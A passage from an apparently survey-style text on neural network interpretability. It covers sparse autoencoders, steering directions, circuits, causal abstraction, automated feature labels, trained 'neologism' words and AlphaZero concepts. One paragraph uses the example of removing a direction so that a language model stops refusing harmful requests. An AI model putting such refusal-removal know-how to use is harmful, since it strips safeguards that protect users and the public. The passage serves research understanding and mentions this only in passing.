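The ordinary network was trained on the same data and, where features were rare enough, kept all 100, so the difference came from adversarial training and not from the amplitudes alone. But the experiment shows that such training discards features too weak to survive the attack, which is close to the definition of "non-robust". Elimadi notes that the networks can be sensitive to the ratio of the amplitudes. A ratio of 2 to 1 would be a harder test than 30 to 1. The networks also reconstruct their input and don't predict labels, so a feature here can't be useful in the sense of E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ.

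Elimadi's earlier runs, in which all features had the same amplitude, are in some ways more informative. Adversarial training still removed some features, and since none was weak by design, their fragility must have come from how the network stored them. Elimadi reports that the dropped features interfered with other features more than the retained ones did. That comparison is shaky, because a dropped feature's vector has almost no length, so its direction may be close to arbitrary.

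### One account or two?

The two accounts are mostly compatible. Non-robust features are predictive patterns in the pictures that a small change can reverse, while superposition concerns how the network stores features. A pattern can be fragile because it is faint in the pixels, like u in the example, or because the network has given it a direction that overlaps with many others. Stevinson and colleagues state explicitly that the same feature could be robust in one arrangement of directions and brittle in another. Adversarial training acts against both kinds of fragility, so its success doesn't favour either account.

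The two accounts disagree about what a perturbation contains. If it contains a predictive pattern that has no name, a complete and faithful explanation will include something that people can't grasp, as Ilyas and colleagues said. But if the perturbation is a sum of small nudges to many features, each of which has a name, it looks like noise only because the nudges are mixed together. Somebody who knew the directions could then describe it in words, as a trace of wheel, a trace of fur and so on through a long list. The description would be tedious but meaningful and faithful, and it wouldn't require any change in training.

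Gorton and Lewis read the mislabelled datasets in this second way. They think the perturbations "encode interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits", and that new networks learn from those. They give no experiment to support this, and a new network could learn something useful from the mixture only if its own features overlapped in much the same way as those of the network the perturbations were made for. Stevinson and colleagues found that class directions overlap in similar ways in networks trained on the same ordinary pictures, which makes this plausible, but a network trained only on mislabelled, perturbed pictures might arrange its features differently.

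Nakkiran's example of black and white squares doesn't fit either account. The squares have only one useful feature, and it is robust. The network became vulnerable to adversarial perturbations because it bent its decision boundary to fit roughly a thousand mislabeled squares. Those perturbations would look meaningless to a person, but the reason they work can be explained in one sentence.

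## Explaining behaviour by learned directions and circuits

An adversarial perturbation can change a network's answer without showing which part of the computation caused the change. To find that part, researchers look inside the network for a direction that corresponds to some property of the input, or for a circuit, which is a set of components and connections that together carry out one behaviour.

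Much of this work is about language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). A model computes an activation for every token at every layer, and the last layer gives each possible next token a score called a logit.

### Finding a direction

The simplest method needs one set of inputs with the property and one without. The difference of means is

v = (mean of h with the property) − (mean of h without it)

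where h is the activation. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and six photographs of dogs produce these activations:

| Photograph | With floppy ears | Without floppy ears |
|---|---|---|
| Dim | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Medium | (5, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Bright | (8, 6) | (6, 6) |

The means are (5, 3) and (3, 3), so v = (2, 0). Adding v to the medium photograph without floppy ears turns (3, 3) into (5, 3), which is what the medium photograph with floppy ears produces. But v separates the two sets poorly, because it depends only on the first neuron. That neuron's values are 2, 5 and 8 with floppy ears and 0, 3 and 6 without, and no cut-off classifies more than four of the six photographs correctly.

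A linear probe tells the sets apart by computing w·h + b, with w and b trained to separate the labelled examples. Here w = (1, −1) works perfectly, because w·h is 2 for every photograph with floppy ears and 0 for every other. Brightness raises both neurons equally, so it cancels out. But using w to add floppy ears also changes the brightness. Adding w to (3, 3) gives (4, 2), which the probe classifies as floppy ears, but the lower second number means that the rest of the network also receives a darker picture.

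The difference of means worked well for adding ears only because the two sets had the same mix of brightness. Without the dim photograph in the floppy-eared set, v would be (3.5, 1.5), which is partly a brightness direction.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018 as a second use for a probe's direction. The researcher trains a linear classifier to separate the activations for, say, striped textures from those for random pictures, and takes the vector v perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. For many zebra pictures, the researcher then computes ∇s(h)·v, the rate at which the "zebra" score s rises as the activation h moves along v. The method's final score is the share of zebra pictures for which this rate is positive.

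All these methods require someone to choose a property and collect examples of it. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, because it learns its dictionary of directions by rebuilding the activations themselves:

z = σ(hW_enc + b_enc)

ĥ = zW_dec + b_dec

The list z holds one number per feature, its strength, and each row of W_dec is one feature's direction. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₀

where ‖z‖₀ counts the features with non-zero strength. Suppose 40 features can rebuild an activation exactly, while 10 leave a squared error of 3. With λ = 0.05 the losses are 2 and 3.5, so training favours 40 features. With λ = 0.2 they are 8 and 5, and it favours 10. Nothing in the formula rewards a feature for meaning something to people or for mattering to the network's answer. Researchers have to check both afterwards.

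### Readable, active, effective

People who say that a network "has a direction for" some property may mean any of the following.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The property can be read from the direction | Predict the property from new activations that played no part in finding the direction |
| The direction becomes active when the property is present, and only then | Check its strength on new examples, including near misses |
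| Changing the direction changes behaviour | Add to it, remove it or replace its value, and compare the outputs |

Information can be readable from an activation even when the feature named after it is inactive. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes "absorption", in which a specialised feature replaces a broader one in some cases. If a dictionary has a poodle feature, its dog feature might be inactive for poodles, even though the activation still encodes that the animal is a dog.

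Steering along a direction v usually means adding αv to the activation h, where α sets the strength. With a sparse autoencoder, a researcher can instead change the feature strengths from z to z′ and rebuild the activation, but the rebuilt version omits whatever the autoencoder failed to capture, which can itself change behaviour. Researchers usually avoid this by adding only the difference to the original activation, h′ = h + (z′ − z)W_dec.

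### Directions that read well and steer badly

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of detecting and steering concepts in two sizes of Gemma 2, a family of open language models from Google. The 500 concepts for each layer studied came from the published labels of sparse autoencoder features, and another language model wrote 144 training examples per concept. The detection score is the probability that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it. For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

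| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The probe and the difference of means detect concepts equally well, but the probe steers less than half as well, as the dog example would suggest. Choosing autoencoder features using the training examples instead of the features' labels almost closes the gap in detection but doesn't improve steering. Bad labels therefore explain much of the poor detection, but a feature that detects a concept well may still be the wrong one to steer with.

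The detection scores are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that only counted the words in each text, without using the network's activations, scored 0.914. A high score for a direction shows that the concept can be detected from it, but in this test the concept could be detected almost as well from word counts alone.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) defend sparse autoencoders in *Steering LLMs?*, although they call steering a form of "controlled damage". They labelled features with the tags that Stack Exchange users give their posts, such as "baseball", and kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum. Features from several forums then steered about as well as LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights, but not as well as prompting. The comparison slightly favours the autoencoders, because the LoRA score comes from the original concepts and the new labels are simpler,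 which also improved prompting. Keeping the best matches shows that some features steer well, whereas AxBench tested whether the feature for a given concept did.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether sparse autoencoder features help probes when data are scarce or messy. They used 113 classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. For each task, they trained a probe on only the features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They then chose the method that did best on validation data, with and without autoencoder probes among the options, and measured its performance on new data. Adding autoencoder probes slightly lowered the average result under ordinary conditions and gave no meaningful improvement with few examples or very unequal classes. When some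 labels were wrong, a plain probe on the activations did better than an autoencoder probe.

Autoencoder probes also often did worse than plain ones when the test inputs changed, for example to another language. Their features have descriptions, which helped the researchers diagnose a probe for the phrase "living room". It used a feature for mentions of living rooms, but also one for materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the probe's score slightly, by 0.024.

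### Active features with varying effects

A sparse autoencoder feature has two vectors. Its column of W_enc determines when it becomes active, and its row of W_dec is what it adds to the activation. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared both vectors with the vectors the model uses to represent tokens. In Llama 3.1, features in early layers mostly recognised particular input tokens, and features in late layers mostly promoted particular output tokens. Liu and Deng then removed features that their analysis had linked to a coherent group of output tokens. In 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the layer and model, this moved the predicted token's logit more than removing another feature of matched size did. But only about a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 had such a group.

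Knowing when a feature is active is a poor guide to what removing it will do. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give an example in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*. Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. They ranked features by how strongly each one's activity was associated with the answer. Removing the top feature barely changed the probability, while removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403.

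They also proved that such associations cannot, in general, determine which function a network computes. Suppose the second neuron has the value 3 on every observed input. The functions F(h) = h₁ and G(h) = h₁ + 100(h₂ − 3) then agree on all the data, but raising the second neuron by 0.1 leaves F unchanged and raises G by 10. No statistic calculated from the observed activations and outputs can distinguish F from G.

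Anyone with access to the weights can calculate the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each neuron. When Guo and colleagues removed single features, predictions from the gradient got the direction of the change right in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for predictions from a probe. The probe may have scored below 50 per cent partly because it read only the last token, so it predicted no change for a feature that was never active there.

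Even a feature that clearly matters may push the output in a different direction each time. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured this with a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. For a feature j and an input c, they rebuild the activation with and without the feature, run the rest of the network on both versions, and subtract the logits:

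Δ(c) = logits without feature j − logits with feature j

The feature always adds a vector in the same direction to the activation, but later layers process it differently in each context. If the effect Δ points the same way for every input, the cosine between any two effects is close to 1.

The study looked at features from three autoencoders for one layer of the smaller Gemma 2 model. Some features were "pointer-like": they were active whenever the model copied a word, applied a rule from the prompt or did something similar. Others were "value-like" and held facts, such as which country a city is in. Only 3 of 239 pointer-like features had one consistent direction of effect. Among value-like features with enough data, the counts were 5 of 7,715, 14 of 1,167 and 6 of 1,750 in the three autoencoders.

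The model relied on the pointer-like features in a task where it had to give the label that went with certain trigger words. Removing nine of these features together cut accuracy from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6 per cent on average.

Copying features should have varied effects, because a feature that helps to copy a word should make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" more likely in the next, and those two changes are nearly perpendicular. "This feature helps to copy the earlier word" could therefore be a good explanation of a feature that fails the consistency test. The results for value-like features are more surprising. Between 14 and 36 per cent of them had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions. Most of the rest looked diffuse or fitted none of the patterns the researchers tested for.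 The study therefore shows that single consistent effects are rare in this layer, but not what the effects usually look like.

### Passing every test by accident

A direction can be readable, active at the right times and effective, and still play no part in the network's normal computation. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an example constructed by Makelov and colleagues, which works roughly as follows. One neuron is 1 when the property is present and 0 otherwise, but no later layer uses it. A second neuron directly controls the answer, but is 0 on all ordinary inputs. The activation's component along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2 is 0.71 when the property is present and 0 when it is absent, so v seems to track the property.

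For an input without the property, setting the component along v to 0.71 changes the activation from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5), which turns on the second neuron and changes the answer. The edit works through a route that the network never uses on its own. Interventions can also miss components that the network does use. If two components do the same job, removing either one may change nothing.

A good score on such tests means little unless a random control scores worse. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights and scored how well short descriptions predicted when the features were active. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, the average scores were similar to those for trained models in several settings. One likely reason is that even a random network gives "dog" a different activation from "cat", so a feature can be reliably active for "dog" without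 the network having learned anything. Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead, and Hoang and colleagues report that versions with encoders or decoders frozen at random values did about as well at probing and editing as fully trained ones.

### Circuits and attribution graphs

A direction describes one step of the computation, whereas a circuit is meant to cover the path from input to output. Formally, a circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that contains at least one such path. In a standard example, the model is given an unfinished sentence such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango, and Kristi gave it to". The model should continue with "Juana", and researchers want to know which components produce that answer.

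They run the model on such a sentence and on an altered one with a different answer, copy one component's activation from the second run into the first, and see how far the answer moves. This is called activation patching. Doing it for every component is slow, so researchers often use the approximation

F(h + Δ) − F(h) ≈ Δ·∇F(h)

where F is the output and Δ the change that patching would make. A single backward pass through the network gives ∇F for all the components at once. The components with large effects form the candidate circuit. The researchers then run it without the rest of the network and calculate the circuit error, the share of inputs on which its answer differs from the full network's.

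An attribution graph does something similar for a single prompt, with features as its units. Its nodes represent the input tokens, the features active on that prompt, the candidate outputs, and whatever the features do not capture. Each connection shows how much one node contributes to the next. If an earlier feature has strength 3, and the vector it adds has a dot product of 0.4 with the vector that a later feature reads, the direct contribution is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. Researchers remove the weak connections and try to describe the remaining paths.

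Researchers calculate these numbers with attention patterns held fixed, usually in a substitute model whose layers are rebuilt from readable features. The graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original network. Researchers can test it by suppressing a feature in that network and checking whether later features change as predicted.

### Many circuits in one small network

A circuit that reproduces a network's answers perfectly might be only one of many that do. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The network was small enough for the researchers to try every possible circuit.

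They found 85 circuits with zero error. For each circuit, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logical operations that fitted all the activations, and found an average of 535.8, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons whose values could stand for the intermediate steps. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, up to about four operations. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few small layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

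The totals probably exaggerate the disagreement, because a circuit counts as new even if it only adds a connection that makes no difference or runs the same algorithm in different neurons. But the two readings of XOR both passed, and they are different accounts of what the network does.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result about causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network runs a proposed algorithm. In one of the paper's tasks, the input is two pairs of items, and the answer is true if the items match in both pairs or in neither. One proposed algorithm first calculates e, whether the first pair matches, and then compares e with whether the second pair matches.

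When both pairs in an input are equal, the algorithm's answer is true. Replacing e with its value from another input whose first two parts differ changes the answer to false. The researcher makes the corresponding swap in the network. An alignment map φ translates the activation into new coordinates, one block of which is supposed to hold e. The researcher swaps that block and translates back with φ⁻¹. The share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

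Everything depends on how flexible φ may be. Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any invertible function, a perfect match always exists, given five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital pictures can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
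5. The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, the second assumption lets the map identify each input from its activation. The map can then compute what the algorithm would do with that input and select an activation that leads to the required answer. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. The researcher therefore credits the network with computation that the map performs.

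This also happens in practice. With a flexible map, a small network with random weights reached over 80 per cent on the equality task. On sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi, Pythia language models with random weights reached 100 per cent, although they couldn't do the task at all. The two smallest models never learned the task even with full training.

### Replies

The obvious response is to allow only simple maps. Sutter and colleagues agree that their result doesn't apply to linear maps. On the Juana and Kristi sentences, linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model had finished training, so they distinguished a network that had learned the task from one that hadn't. But using only linear maps assumes that the network stores the relevant variables along directions. If it doesn't, a linear map can miss an algorithm that the network uses. Researchers had the same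 argument about probes years earlier, because a powerful enough probe can learn the task by itself, and they never agreed on how powerful a probe should be.

A second defence is that the theorem proves only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could find it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. One proposed algorithm, which merely copied the first part of the input, stayed at about 50 per cent even with flexible maps. But Sutter and colleagues measured the 100 per cent for random language models on examples held out of training, so testing on new examples of the same kind is not enough protection. Running the same search on a random network is a better safeguard and takes little extra work.

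Some researchers doubt that an explanation has to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same results. If the aim is to predict or control a network, any account that does so reliably is enough. Defenders of the direction-finding method that Makelov and colleagues criticised also made this argument. It works well for steering but less well for judging whether a model reached a decision for an acceptable reason, because two accounts that agree on all the tested inputs may give different reasons and disagree on the next input.

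Stricter tests can rule out some competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out, and checking it against several criteria at once. They doubt that choosing the smallest circuit would be enough, since a circuit with one more neuron may be the true explanation. They concede that they studied toy networks and that large models may behave differently, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

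Joshi and colleagues recommend stating which explanations the evidence cannot tell apart and claiming only what those explanations have in common. They compare such explanations to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. If every surviving circuit for XOR uses a certain neuron, for instance, the evidence supports the claim that the network needs that neuron, even though its role is uncertain. In a related approach, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tests whether two models share an interpretation without first specifying it.

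### Which inputs a finding covers

Suppose a language model refuses 500 harmful requests drawn at random from some collection, but refuses none of them after a researcher removes a direction. If the model would still refuse 1 request in 100 across the collection, the chance of seeing no refusals in the sample would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent. The researcher can therefore be fairly confident that the model would now refuse fewer than 1 in 100 requests in this collection. If removing random directions of the same size has no such effect, there is good evidence that this direction affects refusal on requests of this kind.

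The calculation covers only requests from that collection. Joshi and colleagues cite circuits that accounted for a behaviour on the test inputs but were brittle when the inputs changed. For a single request, a researcher can edit the activation and run the model again. This shows what the edit does to that request, but not what it would do to another.

If a circuit has zero error on a set of inputs, this supports the claim that its components are sufficient to produce those answers, given how the researcher disabled the rest of the network. A circuit can have zero error when the researcher sets the other components to zero but make errors when the researcher sets them to their average values, or the reverse.

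## Describing learned features in human words

A sparse autoencoder finds its directions without labels, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature responds to. One autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features for a single layer, too many for people to read through. Researchers therefore have language models write the descriptions.

### Writing a label and scoring it

A program collects texts on which the feature is active. A language model reads them and writes a short description, or label, such as "mentions of coffee and related terms". A second model then uses the label to predict where the feature will be active in new texts. The closer its predictions are to the real activations, the higher the label's score.

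Bills and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 for single neurons of GPT-2, an early language model, and other researchers soon applied it to autoencoder features. In one early version, the second model guessed how strongly the feature responded to each text, and the score was the correlation between the guesses and the real values. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses simpler tasks. The detection score measures how well the second model can tell texts that activate the feature from texts that do not. The "fuzz" score measures how well it can tell whether the marked words in a text are the ones that activate the feature.

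A good score means that the label predicts when the feature is active. Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that such a label may not predict what happens when a researcher intervenes on the feature, as McCann (2026) recounts in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*. Later work has found that labels are often unreliable even about when a feature is active.

### High precision, poor recall

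In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) checked the labels of individual features in Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, using published autoencoders for all 32 layers. One feature is labeled as referring to the word "Morocco" and related concepts, but it responds to the letters "mor" more generally, including in "morsel" and "morals".

Suppose this feature is active on 50 texts out of 1,000. Five of these texts are the only ones in the whole set that mention Morocco, and the other 45 contain words like "morals". A model that follows the label will pick out those five texts.

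precision = correct picks / all picks = 5/5 = 1

recall = correct picks / all texts that activate the feature = 5/50 = 0.1

The feature is active in every text that fits the label, so checking only those texts won't show that the label misses nine-tenths of the feature's activity. Overall accuracy also hides the problem, because the model is right about 955 of the 1,000 texts, mostly by predicting that the feature is inactive.

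If the feature responds most strongly to "Morocco", the usual procedure can produce a label that mentions only Morocco and then give it a perfect score. The texts with the strongest activations contain only Morocco, so a model that reads only those texts has no evidence of the 45 others. If the test texts are chosen the same way, the others never appear there either. Kim and colleagues guard against this by dividing each feature's activating texts into four bands of activation strength and taking five texts from each.

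The opposite error is a label that is too broad. Suppose a feature responds only to lions, but its label says "animals". If the test uses 100 texts about lions and 100 random texts, one of which mentions another animal, the label's precision is 100/101. If the random texts are replaced with texts about tigers, dogs and horses, precision falls to a half. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a label better supported if it remains accurate when tested on hard negatives, which are texts that resemble the activating ones but lack the property in the label.

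The coffee study takes its title from a feature in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee". The feature responds to the letters "coff", so it also responds to "coffin". Ronge and colleagues gave the model an unfinished sentence about five people at a funeral who "lowered the". The unmodified model continued with "coffin", but with the feature strongly suppressed, it used "casket" instead. The feature therefore affects the output as one would expect of a feature for "coff".

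Other labels held up well. A feature for coffee in layer 18 responded to coffee terms in English, German and Japanese, and strengthening it changed the model's stated favourite drink from a margarita to coffee. Labels for regret and mourning, for "would have" constructions and for lists also matched both the activations and the effects of steering. Ronge and colleagues chose their cases as illustrations, so the study gives no error rate. They reply that a few easily found failures are a concern if people want to rely on labels for safety. That is a fair reason to check the particular labels one relies on, but a few failures are little evidence about the rest.

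### One label, many features

A label can be true of a feature without distinguishing it from other features. McCann studied 722 features from two small language models. Experts had labelled these features by hand for earlier research on circuits, using only 235 different labels. About 82 per cent of the features shared a label with at least one other, and 101 had the label "plural nouns".

McCann also measured how much a label tells a reader about which feature it belongs to. Picking one feature out of 722 takes log₂ 722 ≈ 9.5 bits of information. If n_a features share the label a, the uncertainty that remains after reading the label is on average

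Σₐ (n_a / 722) log₂ n_a ≈ 2.85 bits

That is like having about seven equally likely candidates left. Some of the experts' notes would have reduced that number. For example, the experts wrote that one "plural nouns" feature is active in algebra and another in scientific texts, but the short labels don't include this.

These figures probably overstate the problem for autoencoders in general. Nearly all of the most common labels concern singular and plural, or "he" and "she", so the collection covers a narrow part of grammar in unusual depth. Many of the features also come from different layers. If a model passes the information that a noun is plural from one layer to the next, the same label may be a good description in each layer. McCann expects different features to share a label even more often when the labels are automated, but did not test any automated labels.

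The usual scores cannot detect collisions, because they test each feature separately. McCann proposes comparing a feature f with the features most similar to it. For each similar feature g, the test uses one text that activates f but not g, and another that activates g but not f. A model given f's label should rate the first text as more likely to activate f. A label that fits both features equally well scores about 0.5, the same as guessing.

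Ronge and colleagues tested whether labels distinguished five coffee features from one layer. For each feature, they chose ten terms that suited its label, such as "WiFi" for "references to cafés and coffee culture", and measured how strongly all five features responded. If the labels separated the features, each feature should have responded most strongly to its own list, but only two did. Three of the other features responded more strongly to the terms for "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" than the feature with that label. That feature responded mainly to words that follow "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", and not to the word "coffee" on its own.

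### Describing the input or the effect

Most automated labels come from the texts that activate a feature, so they don't directly describe its effect on the model's output. For example, Ronge and colleagues tested the only tennis feature in one layer of Llama 3.1 with the prompt "My favorite sport is", which the model normally completed with baseball. Strengthening the feature a little changed the answer to soccer. The model wrote about tennis only when they doubled that strength, and it then listed other sports.

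A label can instead describe a feature's effect, as some of the experts' labels in McCann's collection do, such as "promotes singular verbs". Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish these output-oriented descriptions, which predict a feature's contribution to the generated text, from input-oriented ones. A feature might need both, since "active on plural subjects" and "promotes plural verbs" could describe the same feature and neither implies the other. But experiments by Liu and Deng and by Hoang and colleagues showed that many features have no single effect to describe.

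### How many labels are good?

Kim and colleagues tried to answer this for all 16,384 features of one autoencoder for Gemma 2. Three language models described each feature, and each description received three scores. Three researchers with experience in interpretability then spent about two hours each sorting features into five categories using DECODE, a visual tool that shows the descriptions, scores and activating texts side by side. In the first category, the description explained the feature well. In the next two, it missed a pattern in the spelling or in the context. In the last two, the problem was the feature itself, which either was active on texts with nothing in common or split a concept arbitrarily with another feature. For instance, one feature responded to words beginning with "sta" except "state", and another responded only to "state".

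Each expert assigned a final category to between 85 and 106 features by hand. A classifier trained on their choices sorted the rest. Depending on the expert, 45 to 51 per cent of the features were well explained, and 43 to 46 per cent had no coherent pattern.

The percentages are less reliable than they look. To check them, one author, with help from the language model Claude Opus 4.8, categorised the 233 features that at least one expert had judged. Kim and colleagues measured agreement with F1, which combines precision and recall as 2PR/(P + R), averaged over the five categories. The experts' judgements scored 0.60 to 0.65, but the classifier's scored only 0.23 to 0.29, and the classifier had sorted about 99 per cent of the features. Among the features that the experts judged, 47 to 58 per cent were well explained, but these aren't a random sample, because the system picked many of them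 for being hard to classify. "Roughly half" is a reasonable summary for this autoencoder, with a wide margin of error.

The experts recognised 67 to 87 per cent of the features without a coherent pattern. Sorting by automated scores alone recognised only 10 per cent of them and classed 58 per cent as well explained. The threshold for "well explained" was low, though, at an average score of 0.35, when guessing gives 0.5.

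People also make mistakes when judging descriptions. One expert read the suggested description "missing" before looking at the texts, found few matches and rejected it, but later noticed that the texts contained phrases such as "citation omitted", which fit the description well. The two experts who looked for a pattern before reading the descriptions did not have to reverse their judgements in this way.

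### Concepts for which people have no word

A person who finds nothing in common among twenty texts will call the feature noise, even if the texts share something for which people have no concept. In that case a better labelling method would not help, because there would be no label to find.

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and machines divide the world into different concepts. Each has concepts the other lacks, and even those that seem shared probably differ on close inspection. In 2017, for example, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron" whose value tracked whether a text was positive or negative. That name can lead people to assume that the neuron measures what they mean by sentiment, and a new name would remind them that it might not.

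One proposal is for people and machines to develop new words together, as chess players did with "fork" and "pin". A useful word leaves out enough detail to apply in many situations, but keeps enough to be informative. It also combines with other words, so a person who has learned a model's concept of a good answer could ask for a short answer that is good in that sense.

One objection is that machines' concepts will come to match ours as models improve. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim reply that adversarial examples will probably persist, and that a machine with superhuman abilities must know things people don't, which would widen the gap. Another objection is that a long enough description in ordinary words can express any concept. They largely accept this, but point out how hard it would be to talk about houses if we had to describe a house each time. This makes their thesis more modest than their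 title, because existing vocabulary is sufficient, though inconvenient, if a long description can express any concept.

One method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary. Models represent each word or piece of a word as a vector, called its embedding. Researchers put the new word into ordinary requests, pair each request with one answer that shows the concept and one that does not, and adjust only the new word's embedding until the model favours the first answer. The other weights stay fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

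In the first experiment, the researchers asked Gemma for answers of 400 to 600 words or of 600 to 1,000 words. The original model never produced an answer of the right length on the test questions. When the researchers replaced "ensure" in the request with a new word trained on answers of the right length, Gemma met the length requirement much more often.

The second experiment concerned the diversity of Gemma's answers. When asked to guess a whole number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7. If the correct number is equally likely to be any of the nine, 100 of Gemma's guesses include it only about 20 per cent of the time, close to the 2/9 expected from a model that gives just two answers. Ten random guesses would include it about 69 per cent of the time (1 − (8/9)¹⁰). A new word trained to request a different answer made Gemma's guesses far more varied.

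Length and diversity, however, are human concepts that already have names. These experiments show that a new word can make a model do what people already knew how to ask for. Only a third experiment used a new word to learn how the model judges answers, by training the word on the answers that Gemma rated highest. When asked for "extremely good" answers in this sense, Gemma gave answers that it rated 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" answers. A request for an "extremely not good" answer could lead Gemma to refuse to give a recipe for tiramisu, which fits its tendency to rate refusals low. This is a small discovery about the model, but people can state it in existing words.

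### Asking the model what the word means

A person can use a new word without knowing what it means to the model. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts in a small version of Gemma 3. To find out what each word meant to the model, they asked it twelve questions about the word and had a stronger model condense the replies into a description. They also asked for single-word synonyms.

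To test a description, they substituted it for the new word in the request and checked whether the model behaved the same way. The table shows how much of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training answers each version closed.

| Concept | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
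| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The descriptions work surprisingly well, given that nobody trained the model to describe the words. But a description can pass this test without giving the word's meaning. The description of the word for wrong answers closed 127 per cent of the gap by telling the model to be unhelpful, to give a random word or string of characters, or to refuse to engage. Such answers are wrong, but a reader would not guess from the description that the word stood for incorrect answers in general. The test measures one effect of the description, and quite different instructions can have the same effect.

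Gemma's synonyms were stranger. For the word that stood for single-sentence answers, it suggested "lack", among others. Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median length for a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. The explanation "the model treats this as a request for a lack answer" is accurate enough to control two models, but it would mislead almost anyone who read it, because they would take "lack" in its ordinary English sense.

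They also trained a word for a concept that has no everyday name, namely answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. With the new word, 67 per cent of Gemma's answers met this standard, compared with 28 per cent when it was given five examples instead. The word gives people control over the property, but the experiment did not test whether people could learn to recognise such answers themselves.

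### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Chess is a better test because machines play it better than any human and a good move is fairly easy to verify. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

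AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. For a given position, the researchers looked for a direction along which the activations extended further at each step of the continuation it preferred than in inferior ones. They favoured directions that involved few neurons. They focused on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, since these were likely to involve something the program had learned late in training.

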